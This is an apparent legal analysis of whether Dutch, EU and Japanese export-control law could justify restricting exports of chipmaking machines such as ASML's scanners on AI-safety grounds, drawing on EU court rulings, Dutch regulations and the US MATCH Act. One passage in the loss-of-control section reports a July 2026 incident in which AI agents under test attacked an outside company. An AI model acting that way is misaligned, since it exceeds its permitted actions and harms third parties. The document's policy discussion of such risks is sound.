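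In *Criminal proceedings against Aimé Richardt et Les Accessoires Scientifiques SNC* (1991), the European Court of Justice held that Luxembourg could require its own licence for the transit of goods with a possible strategic use. The treaty protected free transit but made an exception for public security, which the court held to cover "both a Member State's internal security and its external security". Trade in such goods could affect that security.

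But the judges read the exception narrowly, so that a government may restrict transit only if no less restrictive measure would achieve the same aim. Confiscation might go too far if Luxembourg could have sent the machine back to France. The national court had to decide this, considering the nature of the goods, the circumstances of the offence and whether the trader had acted in good faith.

*Richardt* is the judgment closest to the ASML example. The Court accepted that a machine could affect a country's security even though someone would first have to make memory with it and then build the memory into something dangerous. However, the judges treated this link as undisputed, so the judgment gives little indication of how they would respond to an exporter who argued that the danger was too remote.

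### Werner: harm to foreign relations

The German company Werner installed a repair shop with a foundry in Libya between 1979 and 1982. In 1991 it applied for a licence to send a vacuum-induction furnace and coils there. That September Germany had added such furnaces to its control list when the buyer or destination was Libya, to keep them out of the Libyan missile programme. The licensing office refused the application. German law allowed it to restrict exports to protect the country's security, the peaceful coexistence of nations or Germany's external relations.

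The Frankfurt administrative court suspected that the office was more worried about Germany's reputation than about public security. It asked the Court of Justice whether a government could refuse a licence because it feared disruption to its foreign relations.

At the time, the EU's general export regulation guaranteed free exports but allowed national restrictions on grounds including public security. Germany argued that a licence requirement was not a restriction under the regulation. The judges disagreed, because officials can refuse the licence and so prohibit the export. They then applied the definition of public security from *Richardt*, because a narrower one for exports would have let member states restrict trade with each other more than trade with the rest of the world.

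The judges agreed with their advocate general, Francis Jacobs, that foreign policy was difficult to separate from security policy and that a state's security was closely linked to that of the international community. They reasoned that a serious disturbance to foreign relations or to the peaceful coexistence of nations could affect a member state's security, so Germany could require a licence to avoid that risk.

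On this reasoning, the disturbance has to be serious and capable of affecting the state's security, so diplomatic embarrassment alone is not enough. The Frankfurt judge had to decide whether the facts met that standard, but the Court remarked that exporting goods with a military use to a country at war could meet it.

### Leifer: who has to prove what

Prosecutors in Darmstadt accused Leifer and two other men of supplying plant, parts and chemicals to Iraq without licences between 1984 and 1988, and alleged that this had considerably harmed Germany's international relations. Iraq was at war with Iran for most of that period. Leifer argued that a state could restrict exports only to protect its own security, and only when the buyer used the goods for strategic purposes. The Court rejected this argument for the same reasons as in *Werner*.

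The German judge also asked whether the authorities could require an applicant to prove that the goods were for civilian use, and whether they could refuse a licence simply because the goods were objectively suitable for military use. The European Court of Justice answered that both could be proportionate where there was a threat to public security. It gave national authorities some discretion over the measures they considered necessary, and said that the political situation in the destination country might justify a refusal. The national judge had to check that the measures were suitable and necessary and that milder ones would not have achieved the same aim. Criminal penalties were also permissible if proportionate.

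This discretion would help a minister who could not prove what a buyer intended, but it would be harder to use for AI accidents. A company selling chemical equipment can respond to the German requirement with evidence such as contracts and plans for a fertiliser factory, while ASML could not prove that no laboratory would ever lose control of an AI system running on chips made with its machine. Since no exporter could meet such a requirement, it would amount to a ban, and a court would probably assess it as one.

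### A genuine and sufficiently serious threat

The Court has developed a more general test in cases about free movement within the EU. *Église de Scientologie* (2000) concerned a French law requiring prior authorisation for foreign investments that might endanger public policy or public security. The Court held that a state may rely on these grounds only against a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society, and not for purely economic ends. It rejected the French law because investors could not tell from it when they needed authorisation. A Dutch rule requiring a licence for "equipment that could contribute to dangerous AI" would have the same defect unless it set a technical threshold.

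The Court applied the test again in *Xella Magyarország* (2023). Hungary had blocked a foreign-owned maker of building materials from buying a quarry company, because it wanted to secure local supplies of gravel, sand and clay. The Court did not accept that these supplies were a fundamental interest of society comparable to energy or telecommunications. So a government has some freedom to define its security needs, but the Court can still reject its definition.

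Two advocates general have since applied similar standards to national-security measures. The September 2026 opinion in *Autovici* concerned a Lithuanian law, passed after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, under which the authorities had excluded two companies from public contracts. The opinion would require an individual assessment that establishes "a real, present, and sufficiently serious security threat", in the words of Mondaq's *CJEU Advocate General Outlines Strict Safeguards For National Security Exclusions* (2026). The authorities would also have to use current information and review the exclusion periodically so that it did not become an indefinite sanction (Maculevičienė, *The Balance Between National Security and EU Public Procurement Law*, 2026). In the Estonian case, Advocate General Ćapeta concluded that a government needs real evidence of a threat, according to Courthouse News'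 *Huawei ban faces EU law test as adviser weighs telecom security clash*. Neither opinion binds the judges, and the Court had not ruled in either case when Mondaq's summary appeared.

These cases concern companies that a state has excluded from a market, whereas Article 9 lets a state require licences for a type of product. The need for an individual assessment therefore fits a refusal to license exports to a particular buyer better than a decision to list an item. The Court did not use the phrase "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" in *Richardt*, *Werner* or *Leifer*, but it did read the public security exception narrowly in *Richardt* and *Leifer*. A judge reviewing an Article 9 control would probably still apply the general test, perhaps with more deference to the government.

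If a minister relied on classified intelligence about an AI laboratory, ASML would want to know at least the substance of that intelligence. The Court held in *ZZ*, a 2013 case on the free movement of EU citizens, that a state may limit a person's right to an effective remedy only as far as strictly necessary. *Bukla (C-26/25)* (Matevžič, 2026) describes a recent ruling about Hungary as reinforcing the right of people facing immigration measures to know the case against them. An exporter has less at stake than someone facing expulsion, so these rulings apply to export licences only by analogy.

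### Applying the test to military use and misuse

Military use easily satisfies the test. *Richardt* and *Werner* both concerned civilian goods that a foreign state might use for military purposes. Under *Werner*, a government may also consider the effect on its foreign relations. The danger must still be plausible for the country receiving the goods. The Dutch government would struggle to describe the US army's use of AI as a threat to Dutch security while the two countries are allies.

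Misuse can also threaten a fundamental interest. In *Tsakouridis* (2010), on the expulsion of a man convicted of drug dealing, the Court accepted that organised drug trafficking could be serious enough to count as a public security threat. It also confirmed that public security covers threats to essential public services and to the survival of the population. An AI-assisted attack on hospitals or the release of a pathogen would qualify.

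Proportionality is the more difficult issue. If the Dutch government knew that a criminal group was behind an order for processors, it could easily defend a refusal. A chipmaker that buys an EUV machine, however, will sell processors to many customers, nearly all of them law-abiding. Its lawyers would suggest milder measures closer to the harm, such as requiring cloud companies to check who rents their computers. The minister could answer that the Netherlands has no power over cloud companies in other countries, and that a licence requirement is milder than a ban. The court would then compare measures that the Dutch government could take, which would improve the minister's chances.

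### Loss of control

The government's best argument would start from the severity of the harm. In *Campus Oil* (1984) the Court held that Ireland could, in principle, make petrol importers buy part of their supplies from a refinery in Ireland, because the country's institutions, essential services and even the survival of its inhabitants depended on oil. Ireland did not have to identify an enemy who was planning to cut off its supply. An AI system that disabled power stations against its operators' wishes would threaten the same interests. A system that escaped from a data centre in Arizona could also reach Dutch computers over the internet, and the Court accepted in *Werner* that a country's security depends on events elsewhere.

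The minister could also cite as evidence the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which agents that OpenAI was testing attacked an outside company. The incident would make it hard for a court to dismiss loss of control as purely hypothetical.

ASML's lawyers would probably concede that an AI catastrophe would be serious, but argue that the minister had not shown how this sale made one more likely. Other firms would have to make chips with the machine and train a model on them before a catastrophe could happen. The link in *Werner* was indirect too, because a furnace does not make a missile by itself. But a government that wants missiles has a reason to take each remaining step, whereas nobody wants an AI accident and several companies have a chance to prevent it. The Hugging Face agents also ran on existing chips, so blocking a new machine would not have stopped them.

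The exporter could also argue that the restriction is inconsistent. In *Hartlauer* (2009), a case about authorisations for dental clinics in Austria, the Court held that a restriction is suitable only if it genuinely pursues its aim in a consistent and systematic manner. If Dutch data centres could buy the same processors and run the same models without safety checks, the government would struggle to explain why an American buyer was more dangerous.

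Despite these objections, the Dutch government could probably defend a licence requirement for a narrowly defined machine if it published a risk assessment and approved most applications with conditions. For example, it might allow a sale if the chipmaker agreed to supply only laboratories that admit outside evaluators. A flat refusal to a civilian buyer in an allied country would be much harder to defend, at least until better evidence linked additional chips to accidents.

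### Pace

The pace of AI development threatens public security only through accidents or misuse, so the minister's best argument for acting on it is that the government has to act years before the danger appears. An export refusal comes too late once a laboratory has a system it cannot control, and chipmaking machines take a long time to install and use. The minister could also cite leading developers' own calls for a slower pace, which would be better evidence than a prediction by the minister's officials.

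But the same delay counts against the measure, because a judge may doubt that the threat is present if a machine will not affect the supply of processors for several years. The developers also disagree about whether a slowdown is necessary, and one country's refusal might change which company leads without slowing the industry.

A court might also suspect an economic motive. If the Dutch government blocked exports to American chipmakers while European governments were paying for AI data centres at home, the exporter would argue that the aim was to help European companies catch up, which the Court excluded as a justification in *Église de Scientologie*. The government could rely on *Campus Oil*, which held that a measure objectively justified by public security remains lawful even if it brings economic benefits. It could also point out that the refusal would cost the Netherlands one of its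 largest export sales. But it would first have to show a security need, which is the weak point of a restriction based on the pace of AI development.

*Werner* offers another way to justify a restriction based on the pace of AI development. If several governments agreed to limit the growth of frontier AI, selling machines in breach of that agreement might seriously disturb the Netherlands' foreign relations. The minister could then rely on that disturbance and would not have to prove every step from the machine to an accident. A judge would still ask whether the disturbance could affect Dutch security, so a complaint from another trade ministry would not be enough.

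### Would the precautionary principle help?

The precautionary principle allows public authorities to act against a possible danger before scientists have established how likely or serious it is. The Court relied on this reasoning in 1998 when it upheld the EU's ban on British beef during the BSE (mad cow disease) crisis. The principle seems well suited to AI accidents because experts disagree widely about them.

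Governments must still provide evidence of the risk. In a 2003 case about Danish restrictions on foods with added vitamins, the Court required a government to identify the possible harm and assess the risk comprehensively, using the most reliable scientific data available. A purely hypothetical danger was not enough. To justify an AI export control, Dutch officials would need to explain which capabilities they feared and why a particular amount of computing power made those capabilities more likely. They would also have to review the control as knowledge improved.

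The precautionary principle developed mainly in health and environmental law. The judges did not use it in *Richardt*, *Werner* or *Leifer*, and it is unclear whether they would apply it to public security. Arguably they do not need it, because assessing a security threat already involves a judgment about the future. The principle would help a government most when the probability of an accident is in doubt. It would do little to show that a milder measure would be inadequate, since uncertainty about a danger does not show that an export ban is the best response.

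### The general export regulation: protecting health and life

A minister who wanted to use the precautionary principle might prefer Article 10 of Regulation (EU) 2015/479, which allows national export restrictions to protect human health and life. The regulation is the current version of the general law that the Court interpreted in *Werner* and *Leifer*. The European Parliament's *Common rules for exports* (2015) summarises its basic rule as being that exports are free unless a restriction complies with the regulation.

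Article 10 fits AI accidents better than Article 9, and it also applies to goods with no military use. But it is an exception to the same freedom to export, and the Court held in *Leifer* that such exceptions must go no further than necessary. The exporter could therefore raise the same objections about causation and milder measures.

The Dual-Use Regulation preserves national measures under Article 10, so its legislators cannot have meant to close that route for dual-use goods. But the forerunner of Article 10, quoted in *Werner*, applied "without prejudice to other Community provisions", which suggests that more specific EU rules take priority. No dual-use regulation existed at the time of the events in *Werner* and *Leifer*. Now that one does, an exporter could argue that Article 9 sets out the grounds on which legislators wanted states to control dual-use items, and that human health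 is not among them.

The argument would be even stronger for an item in Annex I that can go to the United States under the general authorisation EU001. If one member state could stop such exports by invoking human life, it could cancel an EU-wide authorisation within its own territory. A court might be more willing to accept Article 10 for an unlisted item, because no EU authorisation would conflict with the restriction.

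Governments have used the general export law to control technology. Germany relied on it to control furnaces for Libya and chemical plant for Iraq, but for security reasons. The health ground does not seem to have supported a control on industrial technology so far. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the Commission required authorisations for exports of protective equipment through an implementing regulation of 14 March 2020, which EU Monitor's *Regulation 2015/479* (2015) lists among the related acts. This was an EU measure to deal with shortages, so it is weak evidence of what one member state may do on its own.

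A closer precedent is Britain's restriction, in late 2010, on exports of sodium thiopental to the United States, where prisons used the drug in executions. Britain was still a member state, so a national limit on trade with a non-member country had to fit the exceptions in the general export regulation then in force. Much as a Dutch AI-safety control would, the restriction covered a civilian product bound for a close ally and was meant partly to protect the lives of people abroad. But the drug's effect on prisoners was known, whereas nobody can say which chipmaking machine, if any, would contribute to an AI accident.

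## The Dutch equipment regulation of 2023 and its amendments

The Netherlands has used Article 9 of the Dual-Use Regulation to control exports of chipmaking machines since 1 September 2023. Liesje Schreinemacher, then the minister for foreign trade, signed the rule on 23 June of that year, and the official gazette published it a week later with an explanatory note. Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023) forbids exporting advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment from the Netherlands without the minister's licence (Article 2), and its annex describes the equipment in engineering terms.

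The Dutch equipment regulation does not mention artificial intelligence. But ministers have explained it in four notes and a letter to parliament, and some of their reasons went beyond military use. A minister who wanted to restrict exports because of AI risk could try to rely on those reasons, or could amend the regulation and give a new reason.

### The chain of authority

Article 9 gives its power to "member states", so Dutch law has to designate who uses it. Under Article 4 of the Strategic Goods Decree (*Besluit strategische goederen*), the minister may ban exports of dual-use goods outside Annex I, or require a licence for them, by ministerial regulation, which needs no vote in parliament. The decree is based on the General Customs Act. The decree's original grounds for these measures were public security and human rights, according to Staatsblad (2008), the journal that carries Dutch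 acts and decrees. The *Tijdelijk uitvoeringsbesluit herziening Verordening producten voor tweeërlei gebruik* (Staatsblad, 2021) added the prevention of terrorist acts to match the new EU text.

Dutch ministers therefore have only the grounds in Article 9. These do not include the protection of health and life, which the EU's general export regulation accepts. A minister who wanted to use that ground would need a different basis in both Dutch and EU law.

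The General Customs Act covers only physical goods, as the government acknowledged in 2021, but the equipment regulation also covered software and technology, which a company can send abroad by email. Parliament addressed this in the *Wet van 11 december 2024 tot wijziging van de Wet strategische diensten* (Staatsblad, 2024), which added a paragraph to the Strategic Services Act (*Wet strategische diensten*). The paragraph gives the minister the Article 9 power over electronic transfers of software and technology, on the same grounds. Breaking a rule made under it is an economic offence.

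The equipment regulation has also been based on the Strategic Services Act since 1 April 2025. Reinette Klever, the trade minister at the time, explained the addition as legal tidying in Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2025). The addition suggests that her ministry saw a weakness in controlling software through a decree about goods. An exporter challenging an AI-safety rule would look for such defects first, because a judge can rule on them without forming a view about AI.

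The power over software might itself be useful for AI safety. In the explanatory memorandum to the bill, published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the government cited a fast-changing technological landscape and advanced software that sometimes needed controls for public security or human rights reasons. A minister could probably list trained AI models above some threshold if they had a possible military use and Annex I did not already cover them.

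### What parliament and the courts can check

The equipment regulation and its amendments do not need parliament's approval. Schreinemacher informed the lower house of her plans in March 2023, more than three months before she signed the regulation. Members could question her, pass a motion or try to change the law. Amendments can also take effect quickly, and one published in September 2024 came into force the next day.

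Parliament could have limited the power when it considered the 2024 act. The Council of State, which advises the government on bills, said the memorandum gave only limited reasons for delegating the power to a minister (Staatscourant, 2024). Members of the Labour-Green group asked how the government had introduced such controls before, according to a Tweede Kamer document. Parliament then passed the act with the delegation in it, and approved the words "public security" without confining them to military dangers.

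The courts can check more, but mostly after the minister has decided on a licence. Dutch administrative law does not allow a company to appeal directly against a general rule, so ASML would have to apply for a licence, object to the ministry within six weeks of a refusal and then appeal to a judge, who could also examine whether the regulation was lawful. It could instead sue the state in a civil court. Dutch judges may not test an act of parliament against the constitution, but they may refuse to apply a decree or ministerial regulation that conflicts with a higher rule. They must refuse to apply any Dutch rule that conflicts with directly applicable EU law.

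Article 3:3 of the General Administrative Law Act would be important in such a case because it forbids an authority to use a power for any purpose other than the one for which it was granted. The act also requires the authority to weigh the interests affected and give sound reasons. ASML's lawyers would argue that the minister was given the power in order to keep chipmaking tools from dangerous armies and was using it to slow down civilian laboratories. The minister would reply that the power in the Strategic Goods Decree is for public security, of which weapons are only one part. The wording favours the minister, provided that the danger concerns public security within the meaning of EU law.

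A recent arms export case gives some idea of how far Dutch judges will go in reviewing export decisions. Oxfam Novib and two other organisations sued the state over parts for F-35 fighter aircraft exported to Israel under a general licence. In February 2024 the Court of Appeal in The Hague ordered the government to stop the exports because it saw a clear risk that Israel would use the aircraft in serious violations of humanitarian law. In October 2025 the Supreme Court held that the minister should make that assessment, and gave the government six weeks to reassess the licence. The comparison is imperfect because the legal criteria for arms are more specific than "public security", but the case suggests that a judge would insist on the minister applying the correct legal test to an AI danger but would be reluctant to decide how dangerous AI is.

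### Which machines need a licence

The best-known entry in the annex concerns scanners, the lithography machines that project a circuit pattern onto a wafer. ASML's most advanced scanners other than its EUV machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm). These scanners need a licence if they meet limits on both resolution and overlay.

The resolution is the size of the smallest feature that the machine can print, which officials calculate with a formula:

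resolution = wavelength × K ÷ maximum numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can handle. K stands for the difficulty of the printing process, and the regulation sets it at 0.25. An immersion scanner, which has a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, reaches an aperture of 1.35:

193 nm × 0.25 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 36 nm

The machine meets the 45 nm limit. An older "dry" scanner with an aperture of 0.93 has a value of about 52 nm, so it remains outside the control.

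The result depends on the value of K. The corresponding Wassenaar entry uses 0.35, which gives about 50 nm for the same immersion scanner and leaves it uncontrolled. The Dutch government brought these machines under control by choosing a smaller constant, and did not need a new explanation of what makes a scanner dangerous.

Overlay is how accurately a scanner aligns a new pattern with one already printed on the wafer. The 2023 limit applied to overlay of 1.50 nm or less. In practice, the two limits together covered ASML's NXT:2000i and its successors.

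The annex also listed machines for depositing certain thin films, EUV pellicles and the equipment for making them, specially designed parts, and related software and technology. Schreinemacher's ministry expected only 24 licence applications at the start and about 20 a year after that. She described the requirement as proportionate in view of the security implications and the country's exceptional position in the supply chain. The supply-chain argument could also support an AI-safety rule, but the government could not claim that the burden was light if the rule led to refusals for ordinary commercial customers.

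The regulation does not cover EUV machines, because it applies only to equipment that is not on the common EU control list, and EUV machines were already on that list. The Dutch government has barred ASML from selling them to China since 2019, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. A minister could not use the regulation to stop the sale of an EUV machine to an American chipmaker, but could use it for an immersion scanner.

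### How the list grew and then shrank

Klever extended the list in September 2024 to immersion scanners with an overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm. She explained in the *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2024) that these machines could also help make chips for advanced military applications. The United States had already claimed the right to license some of these sales. After the change, ASML announced that it would apply to the Dutch government instead of the US government for licenses to export its NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i models.

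The version in force from 1 April 2025 added many tools that chipmakers use before and after lithography, including cleaning equipment, more kinds of deposition equipment, and systems that find defects of 21 nm or smaller on a patterned wafer. It also added software that optimises the patterns on DUV masks.

One of the new entries covers equipment designed to raise the number of wafers that a listed scanner processes per hour by at least 1%. This entry controls how many chips a factory can make, rather than how fine their circuits are. A government worried about the pace of AI development would want much the same control, because more chips allow more training. Klever did not give this reason, but the entry shows that the format of the Dutch regulation can cover the quantity of chips as well as their quality.

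In November 2025, part of the list moved into EU law. The new EU entries covered the immersion scanners with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less, EUV pellicles and some deposition tools, so the Netherlands had to remove these items from its own list. The state secretary for foreign affairs, Aukje de Vries, did this through the *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (Staatscourant, 2025), with effect from 15 November. Customs officials replaced the existing licences with licences under the EU regulation.

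De Vries also withdrew a second national list completely. Klever had created it in Staatscourant's *Regeling aanvullende controlemaatregelen op de Verordening producten voor tweeërlei gebruik* (2024), again under Article 9 and the Strategic Goods Decree. When it was withdrawn, the list included high-performance chips and the computers that contain them, under codes that correspond to the current EU entries. The Netherlands had thus controlled AI hardware on its own authority before the EU did, but it can no longer use Article 9 for those chips.

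Scanners with an overlay between 1.50 and 2.40 nm stayed on the Dutch list, as did the entry on faster processing, the cleaning tools and the inspection systems. The regulation requires a licence to send any of them to the United States, although the ministry could grant one licence for many shipments. The more accurate scanners are on the EU list and may fall under the general authorisation EU001. If they do, the Dutch minister has more say over exports of the less accurate scanners to American chipmakers than over exports of the more accurate ones. The minister would likewise have lost control over any tool that the EU list of November 2026 took over from the Dutch list.

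### The reasons that ministers gave

The government's reasons changed somewhat from one document to the next.

| Document | Military reasons | Wider reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Letter to parliament, March 2023 | Military use and weapons of mass destruction, as examples of undesirable end use | Strategic dependencies; technological leadership |
| Note of June 2023 | Advanced military applications, weapon systems, weapons of mass destruction | "Other, significant" long-term implications for public security |
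| Note of September 2024 | Advanced military applications | International security interests |
| Note of January 2025 | Advanced military applications | Undesirable "(military)" end use |
| Note of November 2025 | None | Risks to public security |

In the 2023 note, Schreinemacher wrote mostly about weapons. She wrote that chips made with the listed equipment could make a crucial contribution to certain military applications, and that the ministry needed to know beforehand who would use the equipment and for what. She added that, besides the weapons risks, uncontrolled exports could have other significant long-term implications for the public security of the Netherlands and its allies.

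This sentence supports an AI-risk ground more strongly than anything else in the notes. It expressly goes beyond weapons and does not require a hostile buyer. Its wording would cover a serious accident with an AI system ten years from now. The reference to allies would also help, because many frontier laboratories are in the United States.

But Schreinemacher probably had something else in mind. Three months earlier she had described the government's policy on chip technology in a letter to the lower house, Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023). The policy had three aims, all with national and international security as their starting point:

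- to prevent Dutch goods from contributing to undesirable end use, such as military use or weapons of mass destruction;
- to prevent undesirable strategic dependencies in the long term;
- to preserve Dutch technological leadership.

The phrase "in the long term" appears both in the aim about dependencies and in the explanatory note's sentence on wider implications. The most likely explanation is that the sentence refers, in vaguer terms, to the two non-military aims. An exporter would argue this in court, and would add that a vague sentence in the note cannot expand a legal power.

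Of the three aims, preventing undesirable end use is the most useful for AI safety. The words "such as" make military use only an example, so the aim could also cover a criminal group's use of AI to attack hospitals. It could be stretched to cover the training of a model that its developer could not control, because the buyer's customers would use the chips for that training. It fits the pace ground less well, since each laboratory's use of the chips might be acceptable even if their combined progress were too fast.

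The aim of preventing dependencies would not support any of the four AI-risk grounds. A Dutch government might well fear depending on a few foreign companies for AI, but that fear is about who owns the technology. Refusing to sell scanners to American chipmakers would hardly reduce that dependence and might provoke the Americans to exploit it.

Preserving technological leadership is even less suitable. It is a reason to keep Dutch technology out of competitors' hands, so a minister who cited it would strengthen the suspicion of an economic motive, which the EU Court of Justice does not accept as a justification by itself. It could also damage a restriction adopted for genuine safety reasons. Schreinemacher wrote in the letter that officials assess licence applications against all three aims, and ASML could quote this as evidence that they weigh commercial advantage in each decision.

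The January 2025 note dropped the sentence on wider implications, which had referred to weapon systems and weapons of mass destruction. Klever wrote instead that the chips could serve undesirable "(military)" end use. In Dutch official prose, brackets like these usually mean "with or without this word". The same note uses "(inter)national" security to mean both national and international security. If "(military)" works the same way, she meant undesirable end use of any kind, including military use, and misuse by private actors would be a stated reason for the control. Accidents would fit less easily, because an accident is not an end use, though the training that led to it might be.

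It would be risky to rely heavily on a remark in brackets, since Klever again emphasised military applications in the same paragraph. In 2021, when contrasting dual-use controls with sanctions, the government had also described the purpose of the EU regulation as preventing unwanted military applications and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. But in that document it also described the common EU list as a pure copy of the regimes' lists, which has not been true since November 2025, so a court might give little weight to its description of the system.

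The notes do not limit a minister in the way that the Strategic Goods Decree does. They record an earlier minister's reasons for listing particular machines, and a later minister can sign an amendment that gives different reasons. That would be safer than refusing a licence on AI-safety grounds under the present list, which would invite the objection that the minister had listed the scanner for one purpose and was withholding it for another. An amendment that openly gave loss of control as its reason would avoid this objection. A judge would then have to decide whether the danger was serious enough and whether a licence requirement was proportionate.

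### A rule that names no country

The regulation's text and annex apply in the same way to all countries, including China, Japan and the United States, and differences arise only in licensing decisions. An exporter must state the destination, the recipient and the end user, and Customs may ask for the contract and an end-use statement. Schreinemacher explained in the March 2023 letter that officials assess each case separately, considering the product's properties and possible applications, the end user and the country of destination.

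Article 9 does not require the Dutch regulation to be country-neutral, and a national list may specify destinations. In *Werner*, the EU Court of Justice did not object to a German control that applied only to Libya, although the case arose before the EU had a dual-use regulation.

A country-neutral text suits most AI-risk grounds, because a laboratory can lose control of a system as easily in a friendly country as in a hostile one. A rule that named only China would be hard to justify by the danger of accidents. The present text would let the minister apply the same safety conditions to every buyer outside the EU. Article 4 of the regulation allows the minister to attach conditions to a licence, but according to the 2023 note these are mainly meant to ensure that the goods arrive and that the buyer uses them correctly. A condition that a chipmaker may supply only laboratories with outside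 safety evaluators would go well beyond that, though the article itself does not limit conditions to that purpose.

The rule covers only exports from the EU, so it treats buyers inside and outside the EU differently. ASML can deliver a listed scanner to a factory in Ireland or Germany without a licence, and that factory can make processors for an American laboratory. This gap is tolerable for preventing military use, because other EU states apply their own controls to chip exports. But it weakens the rule as a safeguard against loss of control of AI, since nobody would be checking how the laboratory uses the processors. ASML could cite the gap as evidence that the government was not pursuing its safety aim consistently.

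### Revoking a licence

Article 5 lets the minister revoke a licence if the exporter supplied incorrect or incomplete information, if the licence conditions have not been met, or if considerations of national foreign and security policy give reason to do so. The third ground requires no fault by the exporter and no change in the buyer's conduct, and it does not mention military use.

The Dutch government has already partly revoked a licence under this regime. ASML announced on 1 January 2024, four months after the equipment regulation took effect, that the revocation covered two immersion models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, and affected a small number of customers in China.

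This power is useful for AI safety because a minister could license a scanner and then revoke the licence before shipment if an accident showed that the danger was greater than expected. "Foreign and security policy" is also a broader phrase than "public security", and could arguably cover AI accidents, as it could under Article 15 of the EU regulation. But the minister's power exists only because of Article 9, so a judge would probably read Article 5 in line with Article 9. ASML could also argue that it had relied on the licence, and might ask for compensation. Once the machine is in the customer's factory, revoking the licence does little except block parts and software that need their own licences.

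The power in Article 5 applies only to licences under the Dutch regulation. For the scanners that moved to the EU list, the minister would have to use the general power in the Dual-Use Regulation to revoke licences.

### The MATCH Act

The proposed American MATCH Act would bar ASML from selling or servicing chipmaking machines in China and put up to $9 billion of sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Congressional leaders have since softened the servicing ban, and companies would instead need American permission to maintain restricted tools, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

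By early December 2026 the leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The final vote was still to come. The Hindustan Times reported that allies would have eight months to comply, longer than the 150 days reported earlier.

The Dutch government's objection is mainly about jurisdiction. It told POLITICO that the bill's reach over ASML's sales was unacceptable between partners, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. It also cited the economic risks for ASML, IO+ reported. After a meeting of trade ministers in Brussels, the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, similarly said that controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed, and that the existing European controls were effective, according to Mediafax's *O lege americană privind exporturile către China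 provoacă tensiuni cu UE*. Neither the Dutch government nor Šefčovič disputed that some exports of chip technology should be restricted for security reasons.

If the Netherlands adopted matching controls, the minister could not justify them by citing the American law alone, because Article 9 would still require a reason of public security or human rights. Mediafax described the bill's aim as protecting the American lead in AI, which resembles the Dutch aim of preserving technological leadership and has the same defect as a legal ground. The minister might also cite *Werner* to argue that a serious quarrel with the United States would affect Dutch security. That would be plausible if American military protection were in question, but much less so if the quarrel were only about trade.

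The bill's scope would add to the difficulty. The Hindustan Times reported that it would cover most of the DUV machines that the Dutch rules do not, and so would hit the production of 28 nm chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics. China makes about two-thirds of the world's supply of these chips. The Dutch government limited its list to tools for advanced chips and called the selection "surgical" in the March 2023 letter. To justify the wider control, a minister would have to explain how a scanner that makes chips for cars threatens Dutch public security, which would be hard to do using either the military reason or any of the AI-risk grounds.

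## Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act and the 1969 ruling on its limits

Japanese ministers take their power to control exports from a single national statute, the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949 (FEFTA), whereas Dutch ministers can control exports only as far as EU law allows. FEFTA's limits come mainly from its own wording and from the Japanese Constitution. The current official translation, Japanese Law Translation's *Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act* (1949), includes amendments up to 2022. The Cabinet still relied on Articles 25 and 48 when it revised the controls in April 2025, according to *外国為替令等の一部を改正する政令* (2025) from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which licenses exports.

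Article 1 makes free trade the rule and allows only "the minimum necessary controls", for purposes that include the normal development of trade and the maintenance of peace and security. Article 47 repeats the principle for exports. The English text of Article 1 refers to peace and security in Japan "and" the international community, but the Japanese text in Japanese Law Translation's bilingual edition has "or". A danger only to other countries therefore seems to be enough to justify controls.

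### Four ways to restrict an export

The Act separates controls that protect international peace and security from controls that serve other purposes. The Diet, Japan's parliament, has a direct role in only one of the four routes.

| Route | What the government can control | Permitted reason | Who acts | Role of the Diet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 48(1) | Specified goods to specified destinations | International peace and security | The Cabinet specifies them by order; the METI minister grants or refuses permission | None |
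| Article 25(1) | Technology for designing, making or using specified goods | International peace and security | The same | None |
| Article 48(3) | Specified goods, destinations or kinds of transaction | The economy; international agreements; international peace efforts; an Article 10 decision | The METI minister requires approval, under a Cabinet Order | None, unless Article 10 is the basis |
| Article 10 | Exports, imports, payments, services and investment | A particular need to maintain Japan's own peace and security | The Cabinet decides; ministers carry out the decision | The government must seek its approval within 20 days |

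Article 48(1) is the ordinary basis for security controls on goods. Japanese Law Translation's *Export Trade Control Order* (1949) implements it through a long table of controlled items. According to WorldECR's *Revising arms export regulation*, ministerial orders set the technical specifications, and lower-level notices explain how METI interprets the rules. METI can therefore change a specification without a Diet vote, as it did in its 2023 rules on 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment.

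The catch-all control also rests on Article 48(1), according to training material from CISTEC, a Japanese centre for information on export controls. The list control applies to every destination, but the catch-all exempted a group of trusted countries. A reform due in October 2025 would let METI require a licence for unlisted items going to those countries too, by informing the exporter (CISTEC, 2025).

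Article 25 covers only technology for designing, making or using specified goods, whether a company sends it abroad on paper, by email or in a training course. The plans for a lithography machine clearly qualify, but a trained AI model that answers questions on any subject is harder to connect to particular goods.

The Act may cover rented computing power better than EU law does. Article 25(5) defines a service transaction as one meant to provide "labor or a benefit", which seems broad enough to include processor time in a Japanese data centre. Article 25(6) lets ministers require permission for many services to foreign customers on the treaty, international-peace and Cabinet grounds, but not on purely economic grounds.

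Article 48(3) has two advantages for a government worried about AI. It is not limited to dual-use items, so the minister could require approval for exports of ordinary silicon wafers without showing that an army could use them. It also allows controls for several reasons besides security, though a control must not go further than those reasons require.

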